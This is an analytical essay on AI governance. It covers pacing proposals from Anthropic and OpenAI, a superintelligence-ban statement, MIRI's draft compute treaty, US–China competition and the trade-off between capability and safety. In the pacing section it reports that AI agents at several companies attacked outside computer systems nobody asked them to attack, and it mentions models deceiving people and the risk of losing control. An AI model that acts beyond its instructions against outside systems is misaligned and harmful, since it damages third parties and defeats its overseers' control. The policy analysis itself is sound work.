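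The collaborative and the standards body could still support each other as separate institutions. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries might get access to the shared AI only if they accepted common rules, which is close to the IAEA's bargain. They also note that sharing powerful general-purpose systems risks spreading dangerous abilities, and suggest excluding states likely to use them for non-peaceful purposes.

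### A "CERN for AI"

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together, because few of them could afford its machines alone. People who call for a "CERN for AI" don't all want the same thing. Ho and colleagues use CERN as a model for safety research. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used the phrase for a plan to build large computing centres where European scientists and companies could develop very large models.

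A more ambitious version would develop frontier models and research their safety in one place. Belfield proposes something close to this, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together in facilities with strict security. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than separate projects run by technology companies or single states.

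The best argument for merging AI developers is that they would no longer have to race each other. Safety researchers could also study a model from the start of its training without having to negotiate for access. But racing would ease only if most of the serious competitors joined. Belfield's plan begins with a pilot, later absorbs the remaining projects, and only then reaches agreements with adversaries. Until that last stage, China would face one larger rival and might race harder.

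A joint project would also have the AEC's problem, because its managers would want the model to work and would have to decide whether it was safe. CERN faced a smaller version of this problem before it started its largest collider in 2008, when some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicists who assessed the danger mostly worked at CERN. Outsiders could check their reasoning, however, because cosmic rays have caused even more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. There is no similar natural evidence for frontier AI, so a joint project would need outside inspectors with the power to stop a training run. Belfield's international agency might provide them, but only if the governments that owned the project couldn't also control the inspectors.

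### Two institutes with new names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. ORF Middle East reports that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". According to Kraus, this abandoned a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation.

If security means only protecting systems from outside threats, as ORF Middle East defines it, the new name would exclude much of the concern about loss of control. The British institute has continued to study that danger, so its work has changed less than the new name implies. A government may also find it easier to get rivals and sceptics to cooperate on stopping cyberattacks than on a broad idea of safety that includes disputed social questions.

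The institute belongs to the British technology department, which also promotes AI and in January 2025 published a plan to expand its use. The institute's position resembles that of Japan's nuclear regulator, but it can't approve or block a model, so ministers have fewer decisions to pressure it over. They could still delay an embarrassing report or cut the institute's budget.

The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has a dual mandate of its own. The centre still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but it also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

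The new duty may help safety in some ways, since the centre relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and they may show more to testers they regard as allies. But suppose the centre finds that an American model can help criminals attack hospitals. A European regulator could cite the finding as a reason to restrict the model, and the centre would then be expected to oppose a restriction based on its own evidence. Its officials would know this when deciding how much of the finding to publish.

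## Can governance slow some capabilities while safety work catches up?

Governments could slow frontier AI because training it takes scarce chips and very large data centres. In 2026, American officials mainly held back finished models. Export controls took two Anthropic models offline in June, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Companies also slowed some of their own training.

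People who think that safety and capability partly conflict have proposed three main policies, listed here from the least restrictive to the most.

| Policy | Mechanism | Trigger | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential technological development | Speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones | None, since funders can start at once | Nobody, unless governments also restrict the dangerous ones |
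| Conditional pacing | Hold up training, use or release until safeguards are ready | A model reaches a set level of capability | Regulators, or companies by agreement |
| A halt to superintelligence | Forbid its development | In force from the start, until stated conditions are met | States, probably under a treaty |

### Speeding up protection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. It means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. People may be unable to prevent an invention permanently, but they can still influence which of two inventions comes first.

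Suppose a tool for designing viruses will arrive in five years and a reliable defence in eight, which leaves people exposed for three years. Bringing the defence forward by two years cuts the exposure to one year, and so does delaying the tool by two. With both changes, the defence arrives a year before the tool.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a similar idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. He favours protection that doesn't depend on a central authority, such as vaccines, better indoor air and software that developers can prove is free of certain faults.

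This is the easiest of the three policies to adopt, because nobody has to give permission, but it is also the easiest for AI progress to cancel out. If that progress brings the virus tool forward by two years as well, people are exposed for three years again. Some technologies, such as a model that finds flaws in software, can't be sorted into protective and dangerous, though a developer can help somewhat by giving defenders the model a few months early.

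Buterin went further in January 2025. He preferred to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, but in case that wasn't enough, he also described a way for governments to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. Large AI machines would need a new signature every week from each of three international bodies, which could only approve all the machines or none. This makes it hard to favour one country, but it also lets any one of the bodies stop all the machines.

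### The call for pacing

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Unlike defensive acceleration, pacing can delay a model that a company wants to build.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers publicly supported this idea by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capability could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted slowing down to be an option, but did not ask for a slowdown. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman, chief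 scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

They asked a government because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, which the race models also predict.

In September Anthropic's chief executive asked for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And over the summer, AI agents at several companies had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

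1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

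Anthropic committed itself to the first step. The second needs government support, because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act independently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. That is plausible, but someone could just as easily have said in 2023 that the next models would be better to study. The argument therefore depends on when models become good enough to learn from, and Amodei thinks they reached that point recently.

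### How others responded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within days and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but expected research to continue and thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding a model would reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't stop a company from using the model internally to build a stronger one, which worries Amodei most.

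President Trump rejected the proposal. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The reaction in China was also negative, and Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt to shut China out of AI governance.

The companies did slow down a little. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They also complain that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards.

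Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027, and will delay it further if its safeguards aren't ready by then. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei, the CEO, called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued, so the delay held back one large model but not all of the company's work on AI capabilities.

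### Two proposals from November

Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and set out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the principles would require companies to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they sell it. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. If a model posed an unacceptable risk or fell short of the safety standard for its level of capability, the authorities could block its training, internal use or release.

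The remaining principle is a speed limit. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds of self-improvement a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14 days about 26. The rule therefore limits how often a model can help build a better one, but not how much better each new model can be. A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as a large advance, so a regulator would need a good measure of capability.

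Altman and Brockman suggest limiting how far superintelligence can exceed people and requiring proof of sufficient safeguards before anyone passes each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To set the thresholds, they would combine other tests with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its model is doing.

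Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, which is an advantage over a test that every model eventually passes. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki himself considers it hard to compare between laboratories, and that it misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore meet a perplexity limit and still make its model much more dangerous by giving it more time to reason. OpenAI's figures also come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check.

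The two proposals differ most over who decides. OpenAI's relies on an agreement among laboratories and doesn't specify who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants a law that gives an authority the power to refuse permission. If the problem is that no company can slow down alone without falling behind, the law is the better solution.

Critics doubt that Amodei's plan would be strict enough, or that his company wants it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety group, who says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be, so companies might carry on as before, but with official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees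 with much of Amodei's essay but points to Anthropic's lobbying. The one federal bill Anthropic had supported, in October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. That is close to the opposite of what Amodei proposed a month later. Anthropic could answer doubts about its commitment by backing a bill that contains his five principles.

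Outside evaluators may also see less than Dario Amodei promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in but not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. He calls the original commitment excellent, but worries that companies could comply with the wording of a reporting rule without serving its purpose.

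### A halt until stated conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will be done safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatures.

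The statement has a clear starting point, but nobody is assigned to enforce it, and nobody has settled who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Its organisers deliberately left such details for later. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, argues that lawyers and experts can work out the wording once there is political will for a ban. A commenter from OpenAI replied that "superintelligence" has no agreed definition, and that a ban would probably push development into secret projects.

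Researchers at MIRI tried to fill in the details the following month with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It limits computation to avoid having to define superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times the upper limit to train GPT-4. People could keep using existing models. Members would track chips, inspect how owners use them, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

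The research ban is the most intrusive part, and the treaty needs it because better algorithms would otherwise weaken the ceiling. But inspectors would find forbidden research much harder to detect than a forbidden data centre, because an idea can be written in a notebook and doesn't need the space and electricity that chips do.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress that would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced AI development until the country had comprehensive federal rules. The permanent ban goes further than the statement, which allows for superintelligence once its conditions are met. The bill would bind only the United States, so the objection about rivals applies more strongly to it than to a treaty.

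*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) uses the 2025 statement to divide people who worry about AI into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. Both camps signed a short 2023 warning about extinction, which hid their disagreement. But when Tegmark offered the 2025 statement to the heads of all the leading American developers, none signed it.

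The division between Camp A and Camp B corrects the common mistake of assuming that anyone alarmed by AI must want to stop it, but it now fits the debate less well. Tegmark associates Camp A with voluntary commitments and Camp B with binding standards like those for medicines. Amodei rejects a halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, but he asks for a law that could block his own company's training. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. All three may still belong in Camp A, but the policies they now say they support differ from those Tegmark associates with it.

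### Would rivals carry on?

The most common objection is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses recent estimates to argue that this is less likely than it seems. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers seem to recover about half of that lead by distillation, training their own models on the answers of American ones.

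These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of their lead American laboratories would lose by slowing down. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth about 3.25 months. If the laboratories gave up half their computing power, their 13-month lead would fall to 9.75 months. If distillation still closed half of that lead, the actual gap would narrow from 6.5 months to just under five.

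If the United States permanently capped its computing power at eight times China's current level, China would catch up in three years by doubling its own every year. One country can therefore gain only a limited amount of time by slowing down, which is a good reason to decide in advance how to use it.

Slowing frontier AI development in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from. Lifland and colleagues add that they would also have worse algorithms to steal. This argument gets weaker as American companies get better at preventing copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, an American slowdown will hold China back less, but the United States will have a longer lead and so more room to slow down.

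ChinaTalk finds that delaying releases would probably preserve the lead over Chinese laboratories better than limiting computing power, because those laboratories would wait longer for each new model to learn from. But a company could use its unreleased model to build the next one, so delaying releases would not by itself slow capability development.

### Is it incoherent to pace globally and stay ahead of China?

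The Internet Governance Project made a sharper criticism in August 2026, pointing out that international pacing would require China's cooperation, yet Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips and accuses Chinese companies of stealing from American models. The Project found it hard to imagine "a more incoherent policy stance". The Project was wrong to treat the July letter as Anthropic's own, because individual employees signed it, but the criticism applies to Amodei's September essay, which openly asks for both international pacing and denying China advanced chips.

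TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as saying that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible to give themselves "breathing room" for pacing. On this view, a country that is seven months ahead can spend three months on safety and still be in front, while a country that is level with its rival would fall behind if it spent any time this way. His first two steps therefore don't contradict the chip controls.

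The third step is more difficult. The United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union in the 1970s while restricting Soviet access to Western computers, but the two sides then had roughly comparable nuclear forces. China would be agreeing to stay behind, and it has good reason to ask for chips in return. The policy makes sense as preparation for a negotiation, but it gives China little reason to sign an agreement.

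### Stockpiled computing power

Slowing down could also make later progress more abrupt. If companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips, they can jump ahead as soon as the limit ends.

If the largest training run would normally quadruple in size every year, the first run after a two-year halt could be 16 times as large as the last one, and researchers would have had no models in between to study. Pacing would make this jump smaller but not remove it. If a limit let runs double each year, the largest would be four times its original size after two years, but the available chips would still allow an immediate fourfold increase once the limit ended.

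Whether this happens depends on how the rule works. A government can raise the limit in steps, or restrict chips as well as training. Companies that can't train larger models may buy fewer chips, though they would still want some to serve customers. They can use spare chips for safety research, as the laboratory in Gan's model does. The objection is strongest against a halt that could collapse suddenly, for example because one large country left the treaty.

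### Lost cures and lost growth

Amodei supports pacing even though he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if AI were going to cure all cancer, a six-week delay would result in more than a million additional deaths.

A million or so deaths is still a small number compared with the catastrophe that pacing is supposed to prevent. It is about one in every 7,000 people alive. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the six-week delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.014 percentage points. A year's delay would have to lower it by about 0.12 points. Someone who thinks that AI carries a real risk of extinction, and that the time would be well spent, will find these thresholds easy to meet.

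The figure of a million deaths is also too high an estimate of the deaths a pause in training would cause. New drugs spend years in trials however quickly a model proposes them, and laboratories can keep using existing models for medical research during a pause. Under a permanent ban, by contrast, some of the benefits might never arrive, so its supporters have to show either that less capable AI could provide them or that the danger would never go away.

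### Who would hold the brake?

Whoever decides how fast AI may develop holds a great deal of power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but denies that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. A leading company can gain from a rule that keeps its rivals from catching up, even if the proposal is sincere. Amodei's November plan partly meets this objection by giving the final decision to public authorities, though a regulator that depends on a few companies for its knowledge may come to share their views.

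In *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, says critics call safety advocates opponents of technology, though the ones she knows are enthusiastic about it. She prefers to frame the debate using the distinction between dynamism and stasis from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Dynamism is a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, in which people act on their own knowledge and learn from failure, while stasis is a regulated world that values stability and control.

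Several popular safety policies look like stasis in these terms, including licences for training frontier models and the hope that only one or a few projects will build the most advanced AI. But Toner doesn't conclude that governments should leave AI alone, because a world in which people were dead or AI made all the decisions would be no more dynamic than one run by a committee. She wants society to prevent catastrophes, but would count it as a failure if the only way it managed this was by concentrating power.

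Toner's distinction separates policies that are grouped together as "slowing AI down". Publishing risk assessments, protecting whistleblowers and paying for independent audits all give more people the means to criticise a developer. She also likes defensive acceleration. Amodei's embedded evaluators would fit her approach fairly well, at least if they could publish their findings, but the power to block training that he proposes would not. MIRI's research ban is about as static as a policy can be. It could still be justified, since Toner accepts that some dangers could end dynamism altogether, but only if MIRI is right about the danger. If the danger turned out to be small, the world would still have built a system for inspecting chips and forbidding research, and a later government could use that system for other purposes.

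### Is pacing a way of acting on complementarity?

Pacing means giving up some capability progress to gain safety, so it refutes the claim that people can have more of one without giving up any of the other. The two can still be complements, and Amodei's own case depends on each supporting the other. He thinks capable models have made safety research worth doing, and that AI will deliver its benefits only if people can control it.

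A small change to the earlier example, in which the value of AI was capability times safety, shows that even a halt can be consistent with complementarity. Let the value be

C × (S − 20)

so that AI does more harm than good until safety, S, reaches 20. Capability, C, and safety are still complements, because each extra unit of one raises the value of the other. When safety is 10, however, each extra unit of capability makes society worse off by 10. When safety is 30, each extra unit makes it better off by 10. A government that believed safety stood at 10 should hold capability where it is and work on safety, and the same government should let capability grow again once safety had passed 20.

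People who want defensive acceleration, pacing or a halt could all accept this formula. They disagree about how close safety is to the minimum, and about whether safety can rise while capability stands still. MIRI thinks the world is far below the minimum and might need decades to reach it, in which case six weeks is far too short. Amodei thinks careful companies can stay above it if they slow down a little, and that safety researchers need capable models to work on. If he is right about the research, a long halt would hold back safety too.
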